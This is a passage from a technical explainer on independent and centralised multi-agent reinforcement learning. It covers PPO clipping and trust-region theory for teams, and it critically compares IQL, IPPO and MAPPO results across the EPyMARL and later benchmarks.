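The $k$-step estimate equals the sum of the first $k$ one-step errors, each discounted by $\gamma$, because the critic's intermediate values cancel. Averaging these estimates over all $k$, with weights $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{k-1}$, gives the formula for $\hat{A}_{i,t}$. With $\lambda = 0$, only the one-step error remains, and any mistake in the critic directly affects the update. With $\lambda = 1$, the estimate is the observed return minus the critic's prediction. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\lambda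 = 0.95$.

Suppose robot A takes three steps with rewards −1, −1 and 10, after which the episode ends. Its critic valued the three histories at 4, 5 and 7. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the errors are

$$-1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 4 = -0.5, \qquad -1 + 0.9 \times 7 - 5 = 0.3, \qquad 10 - 7 = 3$$

With $\lambda = 0.95$, $\gamma\lambda$ is 0.855. Working backwards, we get advantages of 3 for the last step, $0.3 + 0.855 \times 3 \approx 2.87$ for the middle one and $-0.5 + 0.855 \times 2.87 \approx 1.95$ for the first. The first action looked slightly bad after one step, but its advantage is positive because it includes credit for the successful lift.

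Robot B receives the same three rewards, and the formula doesn't separate its contribution from A's, so B's actions also tend to get positive advantages, whether or not they helped earn those rewards. Before the update, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues subtracted the mean from the advantages and divided them by their standard deviation, once for the whole batch.

### The clipped update

The agent could now take one policy gradient step and throw the batch away. PPO gets more out of the batch by taking several. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, warn that repeated steps with the plain policy gradient often change the policy destructively. PPO therefore keeps track of how far each action's probability has moved since the agent collected the data:

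$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_i^{\text{new}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}{\pi_i^{\text{old}}(a_{i,t} \mid h_{i,t})}$$

This is an importance weight like the ones Foerster and colleagues used for replay, except that it concerns the agent's own action rather than its teammates'. The agent then maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_{i,t}\,\hat{A}_{i,t},\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_{i,t}\right)$$

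where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest end of it.

For an action with an old probability of 0.2, a new probability of 0.3 and an advantage of 2, the ratio is $0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5$ and the unclipped term is $1.5 \times 2 = 3$. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, the clipped term is $1.2 \times 2 = 2.4$, which is the minimum of the two. The minimum stays at 2.4 for any new probability above 0.24, so the gradient is zero and this sample no longer pushes the probability up.

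The minimum makes the rule one-sided, as the other cases show:

| Advantage | New probability (old: 0.2) | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Effect of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | Raises the probability |
| −2 | 0.3 | 1.5 | −3.0 | −2.4 | −3.0 | Lowers the probability |
| −2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

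Clipping removes a sample's gradient once the action's probability has moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours. If the probability has moved the wrong way, perhaps because of updates for other samples, the sample keeps its full gradient, which pushes the probability back.

Schulman and colleagues compared objectives on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs on each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at $\epsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 without clipping or any other limit on policy updates. The second average is negative because learning collapsed on one task.

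### The critic and the entropy bonus

The critic learns by regression. Its target $\hat{V}_{i,t}$ is the advantage (before normalisation) plus the critic's old prediction. IPPO as Schroeder de Witt and colleagues ran it also clips this update, so that the critic doesn't overfit the latest batch:

$$L^V_i = \max\left[(V_i - \hat{V}_i)^2,\ \left(\text{clip}(V_i,\, V_i^{\text{old}}-\epsilon,\, V_i^{\text{old}}+\epsilon) - \hat{V}_i\right)^2\right]$$

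If the old prediction was 5, the target is 8 and the new prediction is 6, the two errors are $(6-8)^2 = 4$ and $(5.2-8)^2 = 7.84$. The maximum, 7.84, doesn't depend on the exact new prediction, so the critic stops moving on this sample. (Schroeder de Witt and colleagues' paper prints a minimum here, which would choose 4 and let the critic carry on. The standard code takes the maximum.)

Value clipping wasn't part of the original PPO paper. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, list it among nine additions they found in the standard PPO code. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) calls it a stabilisation detail that many implementations omit.

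The last ingredient is a bonus for the policy's entropy, $S_i = -\sum_a \pi_i(a \mid h)\log \pi_i(a \mid h)$, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its choices. For two equally likely actions the entropy is 0.69, and for a 90–10 split it is 0.33. The bonus discourages an agent from settling on one action before it has tried the others. Putting the parts together, each agent maximises

$$L_i = L_i^{\text{clip}} - c_V L_i^V + c_S S_i$$

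where $L_i^{\text{clip}}$ is the average of the clipped terms. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues set $c_V$ to 1 or 2 and $c_S$ to 0.001 or 0.005. The optimiser splits the batch into mini-batches and works through all of them one or more times. Each complete pass is an epoch. Then the new policies become the old ones, and the team plays again.

### What changes in MAPPO

MAPPO replaces independent PPO's critic, $V_i(h_i)$, with one that receives global information, $V(s)$. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu and colleagues, 2021) defines the two algorithms so that this is the only difference. The advantages change because they depend on the critic, but the policy's inputs and the formulas for the ratio, the clipping and the entropy bonus stay the same.

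Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of "global information": all the agents' observations joined together, the state supplied by the simulator, and that state plus the agent's own observation. In their football tasks, each player's observation already describes the whole pitch, so IPPO and MAPPO are the same algorithm there.

In theory, if both critics converge, the local critic's value is the centralised critic's value averaged over everything agent $i$ can't see, so both versions give agent $i$ the same expected advantage for each action. They still differ in how easily the critic learns and how noisy the resulting updates are. The StarCraft and Hanabi results later show when these differences matter.

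### Removing the clipping

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues retrained IPPO on six SMAC maps with different combinations of policy clipping and value clipping to find out why it did so much better than earlier independent learners. With neither, the method is a variant of independent actor-critic, an older algorithm, and it did poorly on all six maps. Policy clipping was essential. Adding value clipping helped on some maps, including *corridor* and *MMM2*, but not on others. Based on single-agent experience, they suggest that value clipping may only help when the critic's estimates are very noisy.

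Lowering the learning rate of the unclipped version didn't bring it up to IPPO's performance, which suggests that clipping doesn't help merely by slowing all policy changes uniformly. It may still help by slowing them selectively, because it stops samples from contributing to the update only when their probabilities have already moved a long way in the favoured direction.

The experiment supports the claim that IPPO needs policy clipping to perform well on these maps, and that a smaller learning rate is no substitute. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues hypothesize that clipping counters some forms of non-stationarity, for instance by suppressing catastrophic updates. The ablation didn't test this, because they didn't measure how much each agent's apparent environment changed. PPO also needed clipping in Schulman and colleagues' robot experiments, where the robots had no teammates. A more direct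 test would be to freeze the teammates' policies and check whether removing clipping then does less damage.

The training settings also make the large effect of clipping surprising, though not impossible. For most maps, including *corridor* and *MMM2*, they specify a single epoch per batch. On a map with six agents, eight games of 128 steps give 6,144 samples, and the mini-batch size is 3,072, which implies two gradient steps per iteration. Clipping can't affect the first step, because all the ratios still equal 1. If the ablation used the same settings, clipping made the difference between success and failure even though it could affect only the second step, when the policies had changed by just one update.

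Engstrom and colleagues found that, in single-agent tasks, the additions in the PPO code affected the final reward more than the choice between PPO and its more elaborate predecessor, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO). Reward scaling, the network's initial weights and a falling learning rate all had large effects. IPPO borrows several such details, so comparing it with an older independent learner doesn't isolate the effect of clipping. The ablation is much better evidence because it holds those details fixed.

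### A trust region for the whole team

*Trust Region Bounds for Decentralized PPO Under Non-stationarity* (Sun, Devlin and colleagues, 2023) looks for a theoretical reason why clipping should help a team. A batch of experience can reliably evaluate only policies close enough to the one that generated it, and these policies form a trust region. The paper measures closeness by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. For example, the distance between $(0.2, 0.8)$ and $(0.3, 0.7)$ is 0.1.

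For a single agent, the theory behind TRPO gives the guarantee

$$J(\pi^{\text{new}}) \geq L(\pi^{\text{new}}) - \frac{4\xi\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\alpha^2$$

Here $J$ is the policy's true expected return, $L$ is the return predicted from the old data, $\alpha$ is the largest distance between the old and new policies in any state, and $\xi$ is the largest possible advantage. As the step gets smaller, the predicted gain shrinks in proportion to $\alpha$, but the penalty shrinks faster, in proportion to $\alpha^2$. A small enough step in a direction where the predicted gain is positive is therefore certain to improve the policy.

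The proof assumes a stationary environment, but an agent's environment changes as its teammates learn. Sun and colleagues deal with this by imagining that the agents switch to their new policies one after another. The total change in agent $i$'s transition probabilities is then a sum of $N$ smaller changes, one for each agent in the team, so it can't be large if every agent's update is small.

The analysis rests on some strong assumptions:

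- The joint state consists of the agents' local states, and each agent sees its own. This is simpler than a Dec-POMDP, where part of the state may be hidden from everyone.
- All agents share one reward.
- Advantages never exceed $\xi$ in size, whichever mixture of old and new policies the team is using.

The result for each agent $i$ is

$$J(\pi_i^{\text{new}}) - J(\pi_i^{\text{old}}) \geq \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_{j=1}^{N} U_{ij} - \frac{2N\gamma\xi\alpha}{1-\gamma}\right], \qquad \alpha = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}\left[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi_j^{\text{old}}, \pi_j^{\text{new}})\right]$$

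where $U_{ij}$ is the gain predicted from agent $j$'s update, the average of $(\rho_j - 1)$ times the advantage. The averages are over agent $i$'s local states.

$\alpha$ is now a sum over the whole team, so keeping each agent's term below $\delta / N$ is enough to keep $\alpha$ below a limit $\delta$. Sun and colleagues show that a policy whose ratios all lie between $1/(1+\epsilon)$ and $1+\epsilon$ has moved by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. Each agent's clipping range should therefore shrink as the team grows. With $\delta = 0.5$, five agents could each use a range of 0.1, but ten agents would need 0.05.

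The joint policy is the product of the agents' policies, so their probability ratios multiply. If ten agents each raise the probability of their action by a factor of 1.2, which is within the usual clipping range, the probability of the joint action rises by a factor of $1.2^{10} \approx 6.2$, a large change in the team's behavior. If each agent's ratio is 1.02, the joint probability rises by a factor of only $1.02^{10} \approx 1.22$.

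As written, however, the inequality can't guarantee that any realistic update is an improvement. Each $U_{ij}$ is at most $2\xi$ times the distance agent $j$ has moved, so the total predicted gain is at most $2\xi\alpha$. The penalty is $N\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that maximum, or 990 times with ten agents and $\gamma = 0.99$. Smaller updates don't help, because the gain and the penalty both shrink in proportion to $\alpha$. The penalty is linear rather than quadratic because one step in the proof takes a quantity that shrinks with the update and replaces it with its upper limit, $\xi$. Keeping that quantity would make the penalty quadratic again. The advice about team size holds in both cases, because it depends only on $\alpha$ being a sum over agents.

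Strictly, estimating $U_{ij}$ requires experience from hypothetical teams in which some agents have switched to their new policies and others haven't. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms instead use one batch for everything, which biases the estimates.

### Clipping range and team size in practice

Sun and colleagues then tested whether clipping keeps the team within a trust region. They used recurrent networks to cope with SMAC's hidden information and left the critic unclipped, so that any limiting effect would come from clipping the policy. In one test, they ran 100 epochs on the first batch. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the average distance between old and new policies always stayed below 0.2. Without clipping, the distances spread almost evenly between 0 and 0.8. With $\epsilon$ fixed at 0.1, the total distance for the team grew almost in proportion to the number of agents,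 consistent with the theory.

The researchers also trained complete teams with different clipping ranges on four maps. A range of 0.1 gave the highest returns throughout, and they rose steadily. With ranges of 0.5 and 1.0, learning soon stalled, especially in the two biggest battles, with teams of 10 and 27 marines. In further tests, those two teams did well with ranges of 0.08, 0.05 and 0.03. A range of 0.01 was too small for teams of five and eight agents because the policies barely changed from one iteration to the next.

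These results are consistent with the idea that larger teams need tighter clipping. They don't establish the $1/N$ rule, because the maps differ in difficulty and unit types as well as team size, and 0.1 was the best of the main settings for both small and large teams. A cleaner test would vary only the number of agents.

Yu and colleagues got similar results with MAPPO, which clips in the same way. On SMAC, a clipping range of 0.05 sometimes slowed learning but gave consistently high and stable final performance, while ranges of 0.2 and above often led to worse policies. They recommend staying below 0.2, the usual value for single agents and the one that Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used. Reusing the data too often also hurt performance. Tens of epochs are common in single-agent control, but MAPPO did well with 5 or 10 and consistently learned a suboptimal policy with 15, with the worst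 damage on *MMM2* and *corridor*. Yu and colleagues suspect that non-stationarity explains both effects, but they did not measure this either.

Another way to limit change in the joint policy is to clip the product of all the agents' ratios. Sun and colleagues tried this on the maps with 10 and 27 marines. It beat per-agent clipping at the same nominal range, and the gap widened as the range increased. Dividing the trust region evenly may therefore be wasteful, since some agents may need to change more than others in a given iteration. Coordinated PPO, an earlier method, also includes teammates' ratios in each agent's update and, according to *Low Variance Trust Region Optimization with Independent Actors and Sequential Updates* (2026), has to clip twice to control the extra noise. Both methods require each agent to know how its teammates' policies are changing, so neither is independent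 learning.

### What clipping leaves unenforced

The theory requires the ratios to stay within a range, but clipping doesn't keep them there. It only removes a sample's gradient once its ratio has passed the limit in the direction that improves the objective. In the worked example, the probability had already jumped from 0.2 to 0.3, past the limit of 0.24, and the clipped term has no gradient to bring it back. How far one step goes depends on the learning rate and the shape of the objective. In Sun and colleagues' SMAC tests, ratios exceeded 1.2 with a clipping range of 0.1 and reached 1.6 with a range of 0.3. The ratios spread further with every additional epoch.

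Single-agent experiments have produced much larger violations. In *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO*, Sun, Kurin and colleagues (2022) trained a simulated four-legged robot with $\epsilon = 0.1$, the best-performing setting. The largest ratio was about 4.5 and the smallest about 0.007, even though the learning rate fell during training. They proposed removing the clipping, measuring the average of $|\rho - 1|$ after each epoch, and moving on to a new batch once that average passes a threshold. This method did better than PPO on many control tasks. The 2023 analysis mentions the same idea for teams but does not test it.

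Samples that have left the range can also keep drifting, because all samples in a batch train the same network and an update for one changes the probabilities for others. Once a sample is outside the range in the favoured direction, its gradient is zero, so it doesn't pull the sample back when other updates push it further. Wijesundara, Baisero and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Ratio-Based Trust Regions for Policy Optimization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is especially harmful in teams, because a teammate's exploration can make a useful action look terrible for a while. They also point out that the usual range of 0.8 to 1.2 is lopsided, since it lets a probability fall by a factor of 1.25 but rise by a factor of only 1.2.

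Wijesundara and colleagues replaced MAPPO's clipping with a penalty proportional to $\rho + 1/\rho - 2$. This expression is zero when the policy hasn't changed, equals 0.05 when $\rho$ is either 0.8 or 1.25, and grows without limit as an action's probability approaches zero. They tested both versions on 47 tasks in eight environments, tuning each separately. On a scale from 0 to 1, the penalty raised the average score from 0.36 to 0.71 on RWARE, a set of warehouse tasks with rare rewards, but only from 0.89 to 0.92 on SMAX, where rewards are frequent. Clipping is therefore a weakness in some tasks. All these agents had centralised critics, so it is unknown how much IPPO would gain from the same change.

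Even perfect enforcement would guarantee only that the policies don't get worse, not that they reach the best joint policy. Suppose two agents receive 10 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 0 if they differ. Both currently choose B. If each takes a small step towards A by choosing it with probability 0.1, the expected reward falls from 7 to $0.01 \times 10 + 0.81 \times 7 = 5.77$. A method that takes only small steps, each of which must improve the expected reward, will therefore stay with B.

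## How did the two baselines perform in the EPyMARL benchmark?

Results from separate papers are a poor guide to whether IQL or IPPO is the stronger baseline, because the two algorithms use data so differently and each paper has its own code and settings. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020, revised 2021), Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues ran both algorithms and seven others on the same 25 cooperative tasks. They extended an existing code library, PyMARL, for the comparison and released their version as EPyMARL.

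Three of the nine algorithms are independent learners: IQL, IPPO and independent advantage actor-critic (IA2C). IA2C is a simpler relative of IPPO that uses each batch for a single update and has no clipping. The other six use information from the whole team during training. MAPPO and MAA2C are versions of IPPO and IA2C with a centralised critic. VDN and QMIX are value decomposition methods. COMA and MADDPG, which did poorly on most tasks, also have centralised critics, but theirs take the agents' actions as input.

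### What the agents have to do

Six of the tasks are versions of Claus and Boutilier's small matrix games. All nine algorithms settled on an inferior joint action in four of these six. The other 19 tasks come from four environments.

In the Multi-Agent Particle Environment, agents move around a plane for 25 steps. The hardest of its four tasks for IQL was Speaker-Listener, in which the speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal but can't move, so it has to guide a listener that doesn't know the goal. The speaker can send one of three signals, and the two agents have to develop a shared meaning for them. Their reward is minus the listener's distance from the goal. In the other three tasks, agents spread out over landmarks, mislead an opponent or hunt faster prey.

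Five of the tasks are SMAC battles. In *3s5z*, two identical armies of eight units fight each other. In *3s_vs_5z*, three units that shoot from a distance fight five that must get close to attack. In *MMM2*, the team has ten units of three types, one of which heals the others.

Level-Based Foraging takes place on a grid with scattered food. Every agent and every food item has a level. Agents next to an item can collect it if the levels of those who try at the same moment add up to at least the item's level. For example, a level-2 agent and a level-1 agent can collect a level-3 item only together. The reward for an item is its share of all the food levels on the grid. If the only other item has level 1, collecting the level-3 item gives the team 3/4, and collecting both gives 1. The name *15x15-3p-5f* stands for a 15×15 grid with three agents and five items. Agents see only two cells in each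 direction in two of the seven foraging tasks, and the whole grid in the rest. In one variant, every item requires all the agents at once. Papoudakis and colleagues used it with two agents because no algorithm learned it with three or more.

The Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE) is even harder. Each robot can turn left or right, move forward, and load or unload a shelf, and it sees only the 3×3 square around itself. There are always as many requested shelves as robots. A robot earns a reward of 1 when it finds a requested shelf, loads it and carries it to a goal location at the edge of the map. It must then return the shelf to an empty space before it can fetch another. Only deliveries earn a reward, so a robot that moves at random may go through many 500-step episodes without one. The three tasks are Tiny 2p and Tiny 4p, with two and four robots on an 11×11 grid, and Small 4p, with four robots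 on an 11×20 grid.

### Budgets, tuning and scoring

Papoudakis and colleagues gave the on-policy methods ten times as many new samples because off-policy methods can reuse old ones. In the particle and foraging tasks, IPPO trained for 20 million steps and IQL for two million. In the StarCraft and warehouse tasks, IPPO trained for 40 million and IQL for four million. The researchers consider this fair because on-policy training generally isn't slower, as long as the simulator is reasonably fast.

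Every algorithm was tuned separately in each environment, using only one task per environment: Speaker-Listener, 3s5z, 15x15-3p-5f and Tiny 4p. A grid search tried combinations of settings such as learning rate, network size and whether the network had a memory. Each combination ran with three random seeds, and the one with the highest return was used for every task in that environment. The number of combinations was roughly the same for all algorithms. The search was narrower for StarCraft, where each run takes a lot of computation.

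The final runs used five seeds. Papoudakis and colleagues tested the agents 41 times during training, for 100 episodes per test, and reported the test with the highest average return over the five runs. In the results below, the agents on each team shared one set of weights, which raised scores on average outside the matrix games.

| Task | IQL | IPPO | MAPPO | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
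| Speaker-Listener | −18.36 | −13.10 | −10.68 | −15.95 | −11.56 |
| StarCraft, *3s5z* | 16.44 | 13.36 | 20.39 | 19.57 | 19.66 |
| StarCraft, *3s_vs_5z* | 21.15 | 19.36 | 18.17 | 19.03 | 16.04 |
| StarCraft, *MMM2* | 13.69 | 11.37 | 17.78 | 18.49 | 18.40 |
| Foraging, 8×8, two agents, all items joint | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Foraging, 15×15, three agents, five items | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
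| Warehouse, Tiny 2p | 0.28 | 20.22 | 21.16 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| Warehouse, Tiny 4p | 0.72 | 31.82 | 49.42 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Warehouse, Small 4p | 0.14 | 19.78 | 27.00 | 0.18 | 0.06 |

### Where independence has a visible cost

The most informative comparisons are between each baseline and a similar algorithm with centralised training. IPPO's counterpart is MAPPO, and IQL's is VDN, which has the same sample budget as IQL but trains the sum of the agents' values. If independent learning limits a baseline's performance, its centralised counterpart should do better.

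On two StarCraft maps, VDN and MAPPO did much better than IQL and IPPO, their independently trained counterparts. On *3s5z*, IQL won 39% of its battles and VDN 92%, while IPPO won 17% and MAPPO 96%. On *MMM2*, IQL won 27% and VDN 89%, while IPPO won 15% and MAPPO 73%. But this pattern didn't hold on every StarCraft map. On *corridor*, where six units face 24, IPPO had the highest win rate of all nine algorithms at 82%, compared with 68% for MAPPO, although the results varied too much between runs to establish a ranking.

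On *3s_vs_5z*, IQL had the highest return of the nine algorithms, but IPPO, MAPPO and VDN weren't significantly worse. IPPO also won more often than IQL, 72% of the time compared with 67%. Return and win rate can rank algorithms differently because SMAC also rewards damage and kills, so a team can earn a high return in a battle it loses. IQL kept up with the centralised methods on this map despite its replay buffer.

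In the foraging tasks, IQL and IPPO perform about as well as their centralised counterparts, VDN and MAPPO. IQL and VDN both collect all the food on the small grid and almost none on the largest. On another large task, *15x15-4p-3f*, IQL scores 0.54 and VDN 0.38. IPPO and MAPPO never differ by more than 0.07. Papoudakis and colleagues point out that foraging agents can get quite far by walking to the nearest food and trying to pick it up, especially when other agents are close by, and that in most of these tasks every agent can see the whole grid.

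### Why did IQL fail in the warehouse?

In Tiny 4p, four IPPO robots deliver about 32 shelves per episode, while four IQL robots deliver fewer than one. Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that IQL does poorly in tasks like this because independent learners can't use information about the whole team and because the data in IQL's replay buffer become outdated.

The results for VDN and QMIX count against both explanations. These algorithms deliver no more shelves than IQL, even though they use joint information in training and their stored samples include every agent's action, which removes much of the confusion about what the teammates were doing. IPPO does well without joint information. Stale data may still have harmed IQL, but fixing that alone wouldn't have made it perform well.

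Papoudakis and colleagues explain the VDN and QMIX results differently, arguing that rewards in the warehouse are too rare to train large networks over joint observations and actions. This doesn't fit VDN, which only adds up the agents' values and has no extra network to train, or MAPPO, which did best of all with a critic that also takes in global information. Rare rewards probably do matter, but an explanation based on them has to account for why they hurt IQL, VDN and QMIX and not IPPO.

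One possible explanation is the sample budget. In the warehouse, an IQL team trained for 8,000 episodes (four million steps), while an IPPO team trained for 80,000 episodes. All four methods that learned to deliver shelves (IA2C, IPPO, MAA2C and MAPPO) had the larger budget. COMA also had it but failed, so the larger budget wasn't sufficient.

The exploration schedule is another factor. In the settings chosen for IQL, VDN and QMIX, the share of random actions fell from 100% to 5% over the first 50,000 steps, which is 100 episodes, or 1.25% of training. *MARL Warehouse Robots* (2025) reports that random behaviour produced 0.05 deliveries per episode in a small warehouse with two robots. At that rate, even 100 fully random episodes would give the robots only about five deliveries to learn from, and their behaviour was fully random only at the start. Once the schedule ended, they mostly repeated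 whatever their barely trained networks favoured. The grid search couldn't fix this, because its slowest schedule lasted 200,000 steps. IPPO draws its actions from a policy that an entropy bonus keeps varied, so its exploration doesn't stop at a fixed step.

Tuning also helped IQL less than it helped IPPO. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned the warehouse settings on Tiny 4p, where even the chosen version of IQL delivered less than one shelf per episode. If all the candidates score close to zero, the differences between them are mostly luck. The search happened to select a network without memory for IQL and one with memory for IPPO. This probably doesn't explain the gap between them, since IA2C and MAPPO also had no memory and delivered 26 and 49 shelves.

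### The same environments with equal samples

Later studies trained value-based methods for longer in the warehouse. In *MARL Warehouse Robots*, training with default settings achieved nothing in the first two million steps. QMIX reached a return of 3.25 with two robots after 20 to 30 million steps, while a plain version of IPPO reached 0.13 after 20 million. Papoudakis and colleagues found the opposite order. The QMIX result suggests that four million steps were too few. IPPO's low return is less useful as evidence, because Papoudakis and colleagues got about 150 times as many deliveries from the same algorithm in a similar warehouse, which suggests that *MARL Warehouse Robots* used poor settings for it.

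Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, gave every algorithm the same number of steps on each task. Their library, PyMARLzoo+, extends EPyMARL with several more environments, including games in which agents see images instead of lists of numbers. They compared 11 algorithms but didn't include IQL or IPPO, so the study can only show how more steps affect algorithms related to IQL.

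Their warehouse tasks are a "hard" version with half as many requested shelves as robots, and all the algorithms trained for 40 million steps. With four robots in the tiny warehouse, the returns were:

| Algorithm | Type | Return |
|---|---|---|
| QMIX | Value decomposition | 0.00 |
| QPLEX | Value decomposition, more flexible than QMIX | 11.73 |
| CDS | QPLEX with an added incentive to explore | 27.37 |
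| MAPPO | PPO with a centralised critic | 17.10 |

Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that value decomposition can work with sparse rewards, contrary to what Papoudakis and colleagues suggested. QPLEX is weak support for this because its margin of error is almost as large as its return. CDS is more consistent and beat QPLEX in all three warehouses. It rewards agents for behaving differently from one another while sharing useful experience, so its success fits the idea that exploration was a large part of the problem. Other incentives were less effective. EMC, which adds a curiosity bonus to QPLEX, delivered nothing in this warehouse.

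QMIX scored zero even with ten times as many steps as in the original benchmark, which rules out the simplest version of the sample-budget explanation. But Papadopoulos and colleagues used EPyMARL's default settings and did no extensive tuning, so the score could reflect either a weakness of QMIX or a poor exploration schedule.

With equal numbers of samples, neither family of methods does better on every task. In a cooperative version of Pong, QMIX scored 199.57 after five million steps, while MAPPO scored 13.22. MAPPO did better on large foraging grids. With five agents on a 20×20 grid, it collected 57% of the food, weighted by level, after ten million steps, while QMIX collected 1%. IQL's near-zero score on the 15×15 grid thus fits a wider difficulty that value-based methods have with large grids, and more samples may not fix it.

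None of these later studies ran IQL in the warehouse. Comparing IQL with VDN there, with both trained for 40 million steps and a much slower decline in random actions, would show how much of IQL's failure comes from learning independently.

### Why a simpler method beat IPPO at foraging

IA2C scored higher than IPPO on six of the seven foraging tasks and tied on the seventh. On *15x15-4p-5f*, it collected 93% of the food, weighted by level, compared with 67% for IPPO. This is surprising because IA2C has no clipping, and IPPO did badly on StarCraft without it. However, clipping would have less to limit in IA2C, which updates only once per batch, than in IPPO, which went through each batch four times in this benchmark.

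Tuning may explain part of the gap between IPPO and IA2C. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned the foraging networks on a task where every agent sees the whole grid, so memory helps little. The search led them to use a network without memory for IPPO and one with memory for IA2C. They kept these networks for the two tasks where agents see only two cells in each direction. In those tasks, an agent without memory forgets any food it walks away from. IPPO scored 0.78 and 0.70 on them, while IA2C scored 1.00 and 0.94. IQL, which had memory, scored 1.00 and 0.86, although it trained on a tenth as many samples as IPPO.

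PPO as EPyMARL configures it seems poorly suited to foraging, with or without a centralised critic. Memory doesn't fully explain IPPO's lower scores, because IPPO also had memory in the runs without shared weights and still scored below IA2C on both tasks. The centralised versions show the same gap, with 0.95 for MAA2C and 0.70 for MAPPO on *15x15-4p-5f*, so independent learning isn't the cause either. Papadopoulos and colleagues found the gap again on larger grids. With five agents on the 20×20 map, MAA2C scored 0.78 and MAPPO 0.57.

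### Equal returns from different behaviour

All of these comparisons rank algorithms by return. In *Coordination Matters*, Cardei, Landers and Doryab (2026) also recorded how the agents behaved while earning that return, an approach they call process-aware evaluation. In foraging, they counted a "load event" whenever at least one agent next to an item tried to pick it up. The failed-load rate is the proportion of these events in which the combined level of the agents who tried was too low to pick up the item.

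With two agents on a fully visible 8×8 grid, MAPPO and IQL did equally well by the usual standard, with returns of 0.984 and 0.994, but MAPPO's failed-load rate was 0.532 and IQL's was 0.188. IQL also collected food about 16% faster per step. When the agents could see only two cells in each direction, MAPPO, IPPO and IQL all had returns between 0.98 and 0.99, and IQL's failed-load rate was again lower, at about half that of the other two.

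A failed load may not be a fault, because the foraging reward includes no penalty for trying. An agent that reaches an item first loses nothing by trying to lift it while waiting for its partner. Cardei and colleagues also measured a narrower kind of failure, in which enough agents were in place but not all of them tried. That rate was 0.034 for MAPPO and 0.004 for IQL. Most of MAPPO's failed loads therefore happened before the agents next to the item had enough combined levels, and many may have been harmless. The difference in speed is better evidence that IQL's agents worked together more efficiently.

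The advantage also disappeared in a larger task. With three agents on a fully visible 10×10 grid, IQL's return fell to 0.303, while IPPO's was 0.992. In the original benchmark, IQL scored 0.93 with the same grid size and numbers of agents and items. Oddly, IQL did better in the new study when the agents saw less of the grid, scoring 0.625. Because the results differ this much between studies, they probably reflect settings and training budgets as well as the algorithm.

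The warehouse results differ even more from the original ones. Like Papoudakis and colleagues, Cardei and colleagues trained IPPO and MAPPO for 40 million steps, with the same number of seeds. The margins are 95% confidence intervals.

| Warehouse | IPPO, Papoudakis and colleagues | MAPPO, Papoudakis and colleagues | IPPO, Cardei and colleagues | MAPPO, Cardei and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
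| Tiny, two robots | 20.22 ± 1.76 | 21.16 ± 1.50 | 2.72 ± 1.71 | 3.40 ± 5.12 |
| Tiny, four robots | 31.82 ± 10.71 | 49.42 ± 1.22 | 18.53 ± 12.70 | 4.70 ± 6.22 |
| Small, four robots | 19.78 ± 3.12 | 27.00 ± 1.80 | 2.71 ± 1.89 | 0.12 ± 0.31 |

With four robots, MAPPO led in the first study and IPPO in the second. One important difference is that Cardei and colleagues used EPyMARL's standard settings without tuning them for the warehouse. They also used a newer version of the environment. Papoudakis and colleagues reported the best test result recorded during training, which raises their figures somewhat. Even so, a ranking that reverses between studies is weak evidence about centralised critics.

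The behavioural measures help to explain MAPPO's low score. In the small warehouse, its robots were blocked on only 0.16% of their attempts to move forward, compared with 2.27% for IPPO. They also chose to do nothing on 19% of steps on average, with large differences between runs, and made almost no deliveries. The low blocking rate is therefore weak evidence of good coordination, because robots that aren't working rarely get in each other's way.

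Cardei and colleagues also built their own test, STAT, in which agents choose from a list of tasks spread over a map. If two agents choose the same task, the nearer one gets it and the other loses its turn. With nine agents and 25 tasks, IQL's agents lost turns about two and a half times as often as IPPO's, but IQL's return was only 4% lower. In a smaller version, adding a penalty for losing a turn reduced IQL's conflicts by 3.8%, compared with 11.7% for QMIX.

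STAT can't be used to test whether IPPO needs a centralised critic, because every agent sees the full state. This makes IPPO and MAPPO effectively the same algorithm, as in Yu and colleagues' football tasks. The two algorithms' average returns are identical to two decimal places in seven of the nine configurations.

### What a fair comparison has to control

Whether it is fair to give on-policy methods ten times as many samples depends on whether training is limited mainly by computing time or by data collection. In a fast simulator, the main limit is computing time. Cardei and colleagues needed about 29 hours to train IQL for 20 million steps in one STAT configuration and about eight hours for IPPO, though the two ran on different software. Papadopoulos and colleagues needed 46 hours to train QMIX for 40 million warehouse steps and 12 hours for MAPPO. In both comparisons the off-policy method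 took nearly four times as long, so a tenfold allowance would have given the on-policy methods more computing time as well as more data. For physical robots, where every step takes real time, equal samples would be the better rule. Plotting returns against both steps and hours would let readers use whichever comparison suits their case.

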